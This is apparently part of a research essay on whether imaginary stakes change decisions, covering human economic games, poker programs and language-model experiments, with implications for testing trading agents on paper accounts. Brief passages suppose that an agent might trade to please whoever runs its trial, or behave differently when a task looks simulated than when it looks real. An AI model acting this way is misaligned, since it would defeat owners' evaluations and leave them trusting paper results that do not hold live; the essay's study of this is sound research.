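A hypothetical experiment could test whether a risk warning reduces the leverage that traders choose. Half of the traders would trade with real money and half with paper money, and half of each group would see the warning.

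| | No warning | Warning | Average | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real money | 4 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Paper money | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The warning halves leverage when the money is real but has no effect when it is paper. A researcher who compared only the two groups' average leverage would find no hypothetical bias, because both averages are three. A firm that tested the warning on paper accounts would discard it, even though it works with real money.

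Fitzgerald expresses the point with the equation

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS

where Y is the outcome, D is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for the others, and S is 1 when the stakes are imaginary and 0 when they are real. The treatment changes the outcome by β₁ with real stakes and by β₁ + β₃ with imaginary ones, so β₃ is the bias in the treatment effect. The difference between the two overall averages is β₂ + β₃ times the share of people who received the treatment. In the example, β₂ is −1, β₃ is +2 and the share is one half. The average difference is −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, which conceals a bias of two.

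To see how much this matters, Fitzgerald reanalysed data from three experiments that had varied both the stakes and a treatment. In one, a dictator game, the money started either in the participant's own envelope or in the other person's. Participants transferred about nine percentage points more on average when the money was imaginary, while the effect of the starting envelope shifted by about ten points in the opposite direction. In an experiment on buying yogurt, imaginary money raised purchases by 18 percentage points but changed the effect of a virtual-reality shop by only five points.

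Enke and colleagues supplied the remaining data. Participants said whether an unknown quantity was above or below an arbitrary number, then estimated the quantity. People's estimates tend to drift towards such a number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The average estimates for paid and unpaid questions differed by about six points out of 100, but anchoring was almost equally strong in both.

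None of the three changes in treatment effects was statistically reliable, so the data do not prove that imaginary stakes distorted any of these treatments. They do show that the average difference is a poor guide to the quantity a researcher needs. The algebra holds regardless of the data, and it applies when an owner tries two sets of instructions on paper and keeps the better one, a common use of paper trading that measures a treatment effect. Even if average results were equal on paper and live accounts, the instructions that did better on paper might do worse live.

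### Investors and professional traders

Students playing for a few dollars may not behave like people who handle financial risk for a living. For *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) recruited 838 private investors from a German bank, 251 professional investors from European financial companies and 638 students. They randomly assigned each person to receive either a fixed fee alone or the fee plus the winnings from one task. The four tasks included a version of the lottery list and an investment game, in which participants decided how much of €24 to put into a project that would either multiply the amount invested by 2.5 or lose it.

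The four tasks and three groups gave twelve comparisons between paid and unpaid choices, and ten showed no systematic difference. In the lottery list, professionals and students were slightly more cautious when they were paid. Payment did not lead anyone to spend longer on the tasks or answer more consistently.

This experiment is the best evidence here that people with market experience can behave alike with real and imaginary money, because chance decided who was paid. But the largest possible prize was €60, and nobody could lose their own money. Hackethal and colleagues make no claim about high stakes, where the earlier experiments found larger effects. They had enough professionals to reliably detect a moderate difference, but not a small one.

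A study closer to paper trading would randomly assign traders to demo or funded accounts and track their behaviour, but none turned up. Broker records cannot easily replace such a study, because traders choose their own account type. Beginners open demo accounts to learn, and those who do well are probably more likely to put in money. If funded accounts showed lower leverage, the cause could be either experience or real stakes. Following the same trader from a demo account to a funded one removes some differences between people, but by then the trader has practised and the market has changed.

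For *The Psychophysiology of Real-Time Financial Risk Processing*, Lo and Repin (2002) attached sensors to ten professional traders during live sessions. The traders' skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, responded to sudden market events, and their cardiovascular measures changed in periods of high volatility. Responses seemed to vary with experience. The study shows that traders respond physically during live trading, but not that real money causes the response, since it had no comparable paper-trading sessions and a fast-moving simulated market might also raise a person's pulse.

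Taylor describes a 2011 study in which Kang and colleagues scanned people's brains while they made real and imaginary decisions about buying consumer goods. The same brain areas were active in both cases, but to different degrees. If trading works the same way, a paper account would produce a weaker version of the real experience rather than a different one.

In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues compared prices for American football games on TradeSports, a real-money prediction market, and NewsFutures, a play-money one. Prices on the two exchanges predicted the results equally well. The researchers suggested that two effects might cancel out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but in a play-money market the only way to become rich is to have been right before, so the wealthiest traders are likely to be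 well informed.

*Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) extended the comparison to other subjects and found real-money markets significantly more accurate for events outside sport. Sports fans may already know a great deal and enjoy forecasting for its own sake, so real money would improve their forecasts less. Traders in both studies had chosen which exchange to use, so neither comparison isolates the effect of stakes. An accurate market price is also weak evidence of how individuals trade, because the errors of reckless buyers and reckless sellers could cancel out even while many of them went broke.

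### Which human mechanisms need someone to bear the loss

Ordinary fear of loss requires a person who stands to become poorer. The changes in skin conductance and heart activity that Lo and Repin recorded have no counterpart in a language model. But a model's training data includes many accounts of people who became careful once their savings were at risk. The model could therefore reproduce the decisions that go with fear, such as taking smaller positions and exiting earlier, whenever its input describes the money as real. Finding out whether it does requires experiments on models, not more evidence from humans.

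Effort is less closely tied to a real loss. In the economic account that Camerer and Hogarth discuss, people dislike mental effort and make more of it when they are paid. A person may forget to check a demo account, but a model doesn't get tired or bored, and the harness decides when it has to look at the market. Yet the students in Nairobi thought as long about large imaginary prizes as about large real ones, so a description of high stakes can be enough to make people think longer. A model that has learned to reason longer about important matters might do the same. This wouldn't necessarily improve its trades, since the students' accuracy rose only slightly.

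Taylor's suggestion about puzzles could apply even to a model that has nothing to lose. A capable model may treat a paper account as an exercise with a correct answer, and the textbook answer is often the option with the highest average return. With a live account, the model might instead draw on the kind of advice people give to someone with savings to protect. It would then take more risk on paper without feeling indifferent to simulated losses or anxious about real ones.

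People care about their reputation even when no money is at stake. Participants in unpaid experiments may exaggerate their generosity or boldness to make a good impression, and play-money traders can compete for a place in a ranking. Developers often train AI models on human ratings of their answers, which can reward whatever impresses the rater. An agent trained this way might likewise trade to please whoever is running the trial.

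## What poker and other games show about stakes

Poker removes most of the execution gap because the rules are the same for play chips and cash, and a bet of 100 chips goes through in full with either. Poker is also closer to trading than choosing between lotteries is, because players act on incomplete information against opponents and can lose their own money. Online sites record every bet and fold, so researchers can study decisions as well as winnings, although outsiders rarely see the cards a player folded.

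Real-money and play-money poker differ in some rules outside the play of a hand. Cash tables usually deduct a fee, called the rake, from each pot, and sites tend to give free chips to anyone who runs out of play money.

### How people play for chips and for cash

Comparing play-chip poker tables with cash tables doesn't show whether the same person stays in with weaker cards when the chips are worthless. Players choose their own tables, just as traders choose between demo and funded accounts, and play-chip tables probably have more beginners. Poker players often complain that nobody folds at these tables. If that's true, a strong player who joined one would have to adapt, since bluffing fails against people who never fold. Comparing tables at different cash stakes has the same problem, because winners tend to move up and losers move down or quit.

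Following the same players through wins and losses avoids part of this problem. In *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (2009), Smith, Levere and Kurtzman found that experienced players typically changed their style after winning or losing a big pot, most notably by playing less cautiously after a big loss. They suggest the players were hoping for lucky cards to erase the loss. According to a finance blog, The Irrelevant Investor, what appears to be the same study covered more than 500,000 online hands, and about two thirds of players played looser after a loss than after a win. Part of the change could be a response to opponents, who may bet more against someone they think is rattled.

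Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, used frequent online players to test two theories of risk. Under expected utility theory, a small win or loss should hardly affect players' appetite for risk, because it barely changes their total wealth. The rival theory is that people judge their position against a reference point, such as the money they sat down with, and become less averse to risk as they move away from it in either direction. Eil and Lien found strong evidence that how long people kept playing and how aggressively they played both depended on whether they were ahead or behind.

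Even people with experience of playing for real money do not seem to maximise their average winnings. *Skewness Preferences* examined 4,450,585 choices in online poker between a safe option and a gamble with known odds. Players had a strong preference for skewness, meaning a small chance of a large win, which expected utility theory does not explain. This preference was strongest among experienced and unsuccessful players.

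None of these studies compared cash with play chips, so they can't show whether losing worthless chips also makes people reckless. Laury's lottery experiment suggests it might, since participants took more risks to avoid imaginary losses than real ones.

### Refusing an unfair offer

Experimenters can control the stakes directly in simpler games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

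Cameron, in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), had students at an Indonesian university play for 5,000 rupiah, a little over two dollars. In a second round against new partners, some groups played for much more. The largest sum, 200,000 rupiah, was about three times a participant's average monthly spending. One group played both rounds for imaginary money. The second-round results were as follows:

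| Sum to divide, in rupiah | Pairs | Average offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, real | 29 | 39.9% | 69.2% |
| 40,000, real | 35 | 44.8% | 91.2% |
| 200,000, real | 37 | 41.9% | 89.7% |
| 200,000, imaginary | 40 | 39.6% | 55.3% |

Offers did not differ reliably between real and imaginary money, but responders rejected far more of them when the money was imaginary and they lost nothing by refusing. Cameron seems to have used a separate class for each version rather than assigning students at random, so differences between the classes may account for some of the gap. In the first round, all four groups played for 5,000 rupiah, which was imaginary for one group. The three paid groups accepted between 77% and 85% of offers, which gives some idea of how much the classes differed, while the unpaid group accepted 47%.

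An experimenter who recorded only the offers would have concluded that paying people made no difference. Trading also involves several kinds of decision. An account label could change how readily an agent exits a losing position without changing the size of the positions it opens.

Some people were willing to refuse offers even at Cameron's largest sums. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, raised the stakes further in villages in north-east India, where the sum to divide ranged from 20 rupees, worth 1.6 hours of work, to 20,000 rupees, worth 1,600 hours. The researchers needed plenty of low offers to see how people responded to unfairness, so they told proposers in the instructions that the rational choice was the lowest possible positive amount. According to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, a later study of the same question, almost all offers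 were then below 30% of the sum.

Both the share that proposers offered and the rate of rejection fell as the stakes rose. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), an outline of the experiment, reports that responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stakes, but more than a quarter at the next level down, where the sum was worth about a month's income. Many people will turn down a fifth of the smallest sum to punish a stranger, which costs them about twenty minutes' wages, but few will turn down a fifth of the largest, which costs 320 hours' wages.

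Most experiments cover a narrower range of stakes. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants, leaving out any that used imaginary money. Larger sums reduced the share that people offered by 0.02 standard deviations in the ultimatum game and 0.14 in the dictator game, where the other person cannot refuse. The researchers had expected a smaller effect in the ultimatum game because the other person can reject a low offer and leave the proposer with nothing. A larger sum gives the proposer more to gain by offering a smaller share but also more to lose if the offer is rejected, so an average effect near zero may conceal both greed and caution.

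Payment of a dollar or less can also affect behavior in some games and not others. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) randomly assigned 756 people to one of four games, either with no stakes or with up to $1 to earn. Stakes lowered the average dictator offer from 43.8% to 33.2%, but had little effect on average ultimatum offers and no reliable effect on trust or on contributions to a common fund. Brañas-Garza and colleagues, however, found no change in dictator offers when people divided £1.

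Paying participants made responders in the ultimatum game more consistent. Unpaid responders were more likely to accept a low offer while rejecting a higher one, which looks more like carelessness than a taste for fairness. All participants had passed a test on the rules, so the unpaid ones understood the game but may have thought less carefully about their choices.

### Cooperation at several prices

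In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, gave each player a sum of money to keep or give to the other, and doubled whatever a player gave. When each started with 300 yen, they ended up with 600 each if both gave and 300 each if both kept. If only one gave, that player ended up with nothing and the other with 900.

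In the first experiment, 479 residents of suburban Tokyo played with 300, 800 and 1,500 yen. When the players chose simultaneously, 84.6% cooperated at the lowest stake. Among those who kept the 1,500 yen, 74.6% had given away the 300. A second experiment with 162 students used only 100, 200 and 400 yen and again found much less cooperation at the higher stakes. Cooperation seemed to depend on how large a sum was compared with the others on offer.

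When the residents played a separate game with a single stake of 1,000 yen and could give any part of it, they gave only 32% on average. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that people who see several stakes can feel generous at little expense, by cooperating when the stake is small and keeping the money when it is larger. They concede that seeing several stakes may also have helped participants work out what the study was about. Earlier experiments had mostly shown each person one stake, and usually found that its size had little effect.

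Television game shows have offered similar choices for far larger sums. Yamagishi and colleagues cite an analysis of the American show *Friend or Foe*, in which cooperation did not vary with stakes between $200 and $16,000. On the British show *Golden Balls*, cooperation declined as stakes rose through the lower half of a range from about $20,000 to $175,000, then levelled off. Producers choose contestants who will entertain an audience, and contestants know that their friends will be watching, so neither show is good evidence of how people behave in private.

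### Why a poker program plays the same for any stakes

Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by five leaves its structure unchanged, so a player who only wanted the highest average payoff would choose the same action at 300 yen and at 1,500 yen. Computer programs that beat professional poker players also make the same choices when every payoff is multiplied by the same amount, because of how they learn.

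They rely on a method called regret matching. An action's regret is the total the program would have gained by always choosing that action instead of following the strategy it used. Let u(a) be the payoff from action a in a given round, and u(s) the average payoff from the strategy s used in that round. The accumulated regret is then

R(a) = sum over all rounds of [u(a) − u(s)]

In the next round, the program plays each action with probability

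p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / sum over all actions b of max(R(b), 0)

Negative regrets therefore count as zero. If no action has positive regret, the program chooses among them with equal probability.

Suppose that a program has to choose between betting and checking, which means passing without a bet, and starts by doing each half the time. The payoffs in this invented example are in chips:

| Round | Strategy used | Payoff from betting | Payoff from checking | Average payoff of the strategy | Regret added for betting | Regret added for checking |
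|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half bet, half check | +6 | −2 | +2 | +4 | −4 |
| 2 | Always bet | −10 | +2 | −10 | 0 | +12 |
| Total | | | | | +4 | +8 |

After the first round, only betting has positive regret, so the program always bets in the second. The regret totals are then 4 for betting and 8 for checking, which give a probability of one third for betting and two thirds for checking. If every chip were worth 100 times as much, the totals would be 400 and 800, and the probabilities would be the same.

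The same holds when every payoff is multiplied by any positive constant c. The program starts with the same strategy, so the first round's regrets are all c times as large. When it divides each regret by their sum, c cancels, so the second round's strategy is unchanged. The same reasoning applies to every later round. Adding a fixed amount to every payoff makes no difference either, because regret depends only on differences between payoffs.

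A full poker program applies a version of this rule at every decision point as it plays a vast number of simulated hands against itself. It weights payoffs by the chance of reaching each point, and changing a chip's value does not alter those chances. The program therefore learns the same strategy whether it plays for chips or dollars.

### When the size of the stakes does matter

A house fee can break this result. Suppose a player must call a bet of $10 to compete for $30 already in the pot, with a 26% chance of winning. The average gain is

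0.26 × $30 − 0.74 × $10 = +$0.40

If the house takes 5% of the final $40 pot, a win brings in $2 less and calling loses $0.12 on average, so the player should fold. But many card rooms cap the fee. With a $3 cap and stakes a hundred times higher, calling gains about $39 on average and is correct again. The fee works like trading costs in a live market. A program trained without the fee would play some hands wrongly at a cash table, but this would be an execution gap, because the program would still value money the same way.

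A limited bankroll matters because a player who goes broke misses every profitable hand that would have followed. Raising the stakes tenfold makes going broke more likely unless the bankroll also grows tenfold.

The result also fails if the value of money, called its utility, does not rise in proportion to the amount. One common assumption is that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that a 10% gain is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Take a player with $1,000 who can accept an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. The gamble gains $50 on average, but the change in utility is

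0.5 × ln(1,600/1,000) + 0.5 × ln(500/1,000) = −0.11

and the player should decline. If the amounts were $6 and $5, the change would be slightly positive and the player should accept. But if the player's wealth also shrank a hundredfold, to $10, the sums inside the logarithms would be the same as before and the answer would again be to decline. A trading program built on this rule would take the same proportional risks in a $10,000 paper account as in a $1,000 live one, provided that it counted only the money in the account.

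### Paying the professionals

People who play against a poker program need a reason to concentrate. In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. The chips had no cash value, but the organisers divided $200,000 among the professionals according to how well each did. Libratus finished about 1.77 million chips ahead.

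Brown and Sandholm used a similar arrangement in 2019 for Pluribus, which plays at tables of six. In one trial, five professionals at a time played 10,000 hands with a single copy of the program. The professionals shared $50,000, each earning at least 40 cents a hand and the best up to $1.60. The programs needed no payment, because winning chips was already the goal of their calculations.

The four professionals who lost 1.77 million chips to Libratus still received prize money. A bad session could reduce their share, but they could not lose their own money, as they could in a cash game. Matches like this one show that poker programs could beat professionals who were trying to win, but they are weaker evidence of how those professionals would have played with their own savings.

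Luck is a further difficulty because one large pot can outweigh hundreds of better decisions. Simulations in *Beyond Chance* (2015), a study of online poker, indicate that skill outweighs chance only over 1,500 hands or more. One remedy is to deal the same cards twice with the seats reversed, so that a lucky hand for the program at one table goes to a human at the other. Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played an earlier program, Polaris, this way. Card Player, a poker magazine, reports that in their first session Eslami won $465 and Laak lost $395. Their combined profit of $70 equaled only seven of the game's smaller bets, and the session counted as a tie.

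Brown and Sandholm applied AIVAT, a statistical correction that subtracts an estimate of luck from each result, to Pluribus's results. Suppose the next card has a one-in-four chance of improving a player's position by 60 chips and otherwise worsens it by 20, so the average change is zero. If the good card comes and the player goes on to win 70 chips, AIVAT subtracts the 60 that came from the card and records a gain of 10. If the bad card comes and the player loses 25, it adds back 20 and records a loss of 5.

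AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities the researchers know. The corrections average zero whatever estimates they use, so poor estimates leave more noise in the results but don't favour either side. Neil Burch and colleagues, who developed AIVAT, reported that it cut the number of hands needed for a conclusion more than tenfold. Using it, researchers estimated from 10,000 hands that Pluribus won 4.8 chips a hand, with a standard error (the typical size of the remaining chance error) of 2.5. In trading, nobody knows the true probabilities of the next price movement, so an evaluator can't correct for luck as reliably.

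### Language models at the table

Regret matching uses only the numbers in its payoffs, whereas a language model works from a description of the game. That description may include whether a chip is worth a cent, a dollar or nothing, and the model can respond to this information even when it doesn't change the best strategy.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, tested this in the prisoner's dilemma that Yamagishi and colleagues had given to students. They asked each of three models to imagine being a Japanese college student, and ran each one 400 times through games for 100, 200 and 400 yen in varying order. The models cooperated in the following shares of valid answers:

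| Model | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 59.6% | 63.7% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 56.9% | 60.4% | 64.7% |

None of the three models reproduced the human pattern of cooperating less as the stakes rose. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated slightly more, and ChatGPT-4 did not respond to the stakes. The order of the games affected cooperation more than the money did. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whichever sum came first.

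Polachek and colleagues then reworded the same game, calling the choices Strategy A and Strategy B. With this wording, ChatGPT-4 never cooperated at any stake, although the payoffs were identical. A tester who rewrote a whole prompt to announce real money could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of stakes. These models are several generations old and the sums were small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current trading agents.

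In October 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em poker in the PokerBattle contest, each with a simulated bankroll of $100,000. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, added two-player hold'em to their Game Arena, where models also play for chips without cash value. Both contests ranked the models, but neither included a group that believed it was playing for cash, so the rankings can't show whether such a belief changes how a model plays.

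Poker would suit a comparison of play money and real money well, because a researcher could repeat the same hands and change only the sentence stating what the chips are worth. The opponent and its description would also have to stay fixed. A model trained on a lot of writing about poker may predict tougher opponents at a $200 table than at a play-chip table, and it makes sense to bluff less often against players who rarely fold. The model's play would then change with the stakes even if the value of the money itself didn't influence its decisions.

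## What language models do when a prompt states the stakes

A trading agent's input has many places where an account label, whether explicit or indirect, could appear.

### How an account label reaches an agent

The most direct way to tell an agent that its money isn't real is a sentence in the instructions, such as "this is a paper trading account", but tool names can also reveal it. *LiveOption* (2026), a framework for testing agents that trade options, includes a simulated brokerage called the Paper Money Simulator, where an agent can check its cash and margin and place, change or cancel orders. If a developer put that phrase in a tool's name or web address, the agent would read it every time it looked up its balance.

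Account figures can also suggest that the money is simulated. In the turn from Lopez-Lira's simulated market described earlier, the agent's available cash and the money committed to its orders added up to exactly $1,000,000. Few people's brokerage accounts hold such a round amount. A long run of orders filled completely at the displayed price is a similar clue, although a small live account in a busy market could have the same record.

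Some harnesses store an agent's notes and include them in later inputs. A note from a paper trial, such as "this account never pays funding", could then still be in the agent's inputs during live trading, even after the owner has removed every mention of paper from the instructions. Reports of earlier results can also affect trading. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, readers of loss memos traded 508,000 ounces more on one January day than readers of gain memos. A live agent that receives the results of its paper trial might therefore trade differently, even if nothing identifies those results as simulated.

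Training can give an agent habits that don't depend on how the money is described in the prompt. A developer who trains an agent by trial and error in a simulator rewards whatever works there, which might include placing large orders that a real market would never fill. The agent would do the same in paper and real accounts, so its live results could suffer even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Its behaviour could differ between accounts if training had rewarded different behaviour in tasks that looked simulated and tasks that looked real. The agent might then respond to how a task looks, even without being told whether the money is real.

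A conventional trading program that receives only prices and positions can't be told whether the money is real. But it can still act differently in live trading, because orders may not fill as they do in a simulator. Suppose a program aims to hold 100 shares whenever the price is above its 20-day average and none when it is below. If a live order for 100 shares fills only 40, the program's next input shows a position of 40, and it orders another 60. In a simulator that fills every order completely, the program would not have placed the second order.

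### Larger sums

Most experiments that state stakes to language models vary the amount of money. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten models the instructions from the ultimatum-game experiment in Indian villages, where proposers had offered a smaller share as the sum grew. The models divided sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees (about $2,400). They also played a dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse the offer. Each model answered 150 times for every combination of game, sum and initial wealth, for a total of 3,000 answers per model.

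In the ultimatum game, only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share each time the sum increased, and its offers were much lower than the villagers'. The other nine models' offers rose and fell irregularly or hardly changed. Five of the ten models generally offered more when the other player could refuse than when they could not, as a player trying to avoid rejection would. The other five did not, so they may have failed to follow the human pattern because they understood the game poorly rather than because they were indifferent to money.

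Several newer models respond more regularly to the size of a gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a certain amount and an even chance of getting either half or one and a half times a stated average. They raised that average from $10 to $10 million and measured the risk premium, the share of the average payoff that a model would give up for certainty. The approximate results were as follows:

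| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |

A premium of 15% at the highest stakes means a model would accept a guaranteed $8.5 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every amount.

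These dollars were all imaginary, and the experiment did not compare them with dollars described as real. It shows that some models respond to a large number, but it doesn't show that they respond to real money. A model that becomes careful when a prompt includes "$1,000,000" might be just as careful with a million paper dollars.

Owners often change both things at once when they go live. Let R(x, b) be the risk an agent takes with an account of size x when it believes b about the account. For an owner who moves from a $10,000 paper account to a $1 million live one, the change in risk is

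R($1m, live) − R($10k, paper) = [R($1m, live) − R($1m, paper)] + [R($1m, paper) − R($10k, paper)]

An owner who moves an agent from a paper account to a larger live one changes both whether the money is real and how much of it there is. If the agent becomes more cautious, the owner can't tell which change caused it. An owner who goes from a $100,000 paper account to a $1,000 live one may see no change, because the smaller sum makes the agent bolder while the live label makes it more careful.

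### Wealth and occupation

An account balance also shows how wealthy the trader is, which can affect a decision separately from the sum at stake. In half of their runs, Polachek and colleagues told the models that they already had 493 rupees, and in the other half that they had none. Earlier earnings had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less when it started with money. The reduction was substantial for GPT-4o and three other models, but very small for Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

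Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average payoff is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

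which has no limit, yet people usually offer only a small sum. So did the models. With the usual randomness in their answers, 26 of the 28 named a finite amount, and the median bid was $10.

This resemblance to human caution disappeared when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses. The limit reduced the average payoff from infinity to $21, and 26 models bid in line with that figure. The median bid for the unlimited game had been only $10, so many models offered more for the limited game even though the limit could only reduce the payoff. The models seem to have given a conventional, cautious answer when the average was infinite and calculated their bids when it was finite.

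Stating the player's wealth had much less influence. When Huang and colleagues gave the player $100 or $10,000, or in another version a job with a low, middle or high income, many models' bids changed weakly or inconsistently. A person with more money would normally bid somewhat more, but far from all of it. These results suggest that describing the decision-maker has little effect when a model can calculate an answer. A trading agent rarely can, because it doesn't know the true odds of the next price movement, so a label might affect trades more than it affects lottery bids.

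One experiment with personas appears to show a very large effect of wealth. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play simulated slot machines as a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50. The model could bet or stop in each round, for up to 50 rounds. Across 150 sessions per persona, the rich one lasted an average of 1.1 rounds, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. The poor persona's average bet was $6.74, but that was 13.5% of its starting money, compared with 4.5% for the middle-income persona.

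Each persona also came with its own goal. The rich one's instructions were to preserve wealth and "avoid unnecessary risk", while the poor one's were to "take calculated risks". GPT-4.1 may simply have followed these instructions. Dubedy argues that the behaviour went well beyond the wording, which did not specify how long to play or how much to bet. But a vague instruction to take risks can still produce a long session. To separate the effect of the goal from that of the starting balance, an experimenter would have to test each goal with each balance.

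### Promised payments and the word "real"

Some users promise a model a tip in the hope of getting a better answer. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this by adding sentences to prompts that ranged from a refusal to tip to a promise of $1,000 for a perfect response. It used GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, all several generations old. *Artificial Effort* (2026) describes a related design that separately varies an offer of pay for each correct answer and a request to act like a human.

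Tests of this kind measure how well a model performs a task, not how much risk it takes, and the promised money would go to the model rather than to the account's owner. Even a strong effect of tips would therefore be weak evidence about live trading. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* comes closer by measuring the consistency of economic choices, but the effect it found is again one of payment size. Multiplying the imaginary payments by 10, 100 and 1,000 made the choices of Qwen, an Alibaba model, considerably less consistent.

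Some models choose differently depending on whose money is at risk. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered a gamble worth ten tokens on average, Claude Opus 5 preferred a certain payment of at least about 8.0 tokens when choosing for a person, and at least about 9.1 when choosing for itself. Telling it that each of the person's tokens was worth $10 did not reliably change its choices further. The same information made Gemini 3.8 Flash more cautious by 0.67 tokens and Kimi K3 slightly bolder. GPT-5.6 chose the same way for a person as for itself. Labelling an account as live could therefore influence some agents mainly by indicating that somebody owns it.

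The researchers also gave the models realistic decisions. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund had to choose between a fund projected to return 5.5% a year and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated nearly every other scenario as plain arithmetic but became more cautious in this one. Opus 5 explained its caution by citing the manager's duty to the teachers and the harm a shortfall would do to retirees. It is unclear whether the models were responding to whose money it was or to investment advice in their training data. Either way, evidence that current models ignore context in lotteries may not apply to finance.

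The same project contains the closest thing to a test of real against hypothetical stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues gave four models a choice between a guaranteed amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and added one of several sentences to the prompt. One was "The Tokens are hypothetical." and another was "The Tokens are real and will be tallied across rounds." The second sentence also introduces a running score, so it is not an exact counterpart of the first.

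The researchers report how much the certain payment that a model treated as equal to the gamble varied across all the added sentences, but they don't give separate results for these two. They left out the fifth of the versions with the most variable results. Among the rest, the certain payment varied by at most 0.001 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the payment for Opus by almost as much, 0.86 tokens, so the information in the added sentences may not have caused the change. The near-zero results for the other three models are a reason to expect a label to have little effect, but the omitted versions could have included the sentence about real tokens.

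A search turned up no published experiment that changed only the account label given to a trading agent.

### Trades can change while forecasts stay the same

An experiment with images shows why testers should record an agent's trades as well as its forecasts. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3, while the stock either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying, and a bad one had a 25% chance. Each model completed 100 blocks of six choices. The stock's type stayed the same within a block, and the model had to infer it from the results.

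The models could work out the right choice exactly. After n results, k of them gains, the probability that the stock is good is

p = 1/(1 + 3^(n − 2k))

The stock's average payoff is then 10p − 5 dollars. This exceeds the bond's $3 only if p is above 0.8. After one gain, p is 0.75 and the bond is still the better choice. After two gains out of two, p is 0.9 and the stock is better.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model an image and asked what past events the image brought to mind. The images ranged from a murder scene to a marriage proposal, and Zheng told the model they were unrelated to the investment. After each choice, the model saw the stock's result and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

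The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the most negative images and about 52% of the time after the most positive. The images were ranked from negative to positive and divided into tenths. In a statistical model that controlled for factors such as earlier earnings and stated probabilities, moving up one tenth raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. Ten times this is the paper's main result of 16.8 points, although moving from the lowest tenth to the highest takes only nine steps, or about 15 points. Images of financial markets had the strongest effect, but images of sport and weather also affected the choice.

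The models' stated probabilities averaged about 50% for every group of images and stayed close to the correct values. But at the same stated probability, a model was more likely to buy the stock after a positive image than after a negative one.

An account label could affect a trading agent in the same way. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of rising on both paper and live accounts, but puts 5% of its balance into the paper trade and only 2% into the live one. A tester who compared only the forecasts would see no difference, even though the agent's exposure fell by more than half. The smaller live trade is not necessarily a mistake, because an owner might well want more caution with real money, whereas the images were irrelevant to the investment.

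In another version of the experiment, Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image, and the image had a small but reliable effect on the forecast too. The main experiment may have shown no apparent effect on forecasts partly because the models gave them later, after seeing the stock's result. A tester who asks for a forecast long after the agent has read the account label could miss an effect for the same reason.

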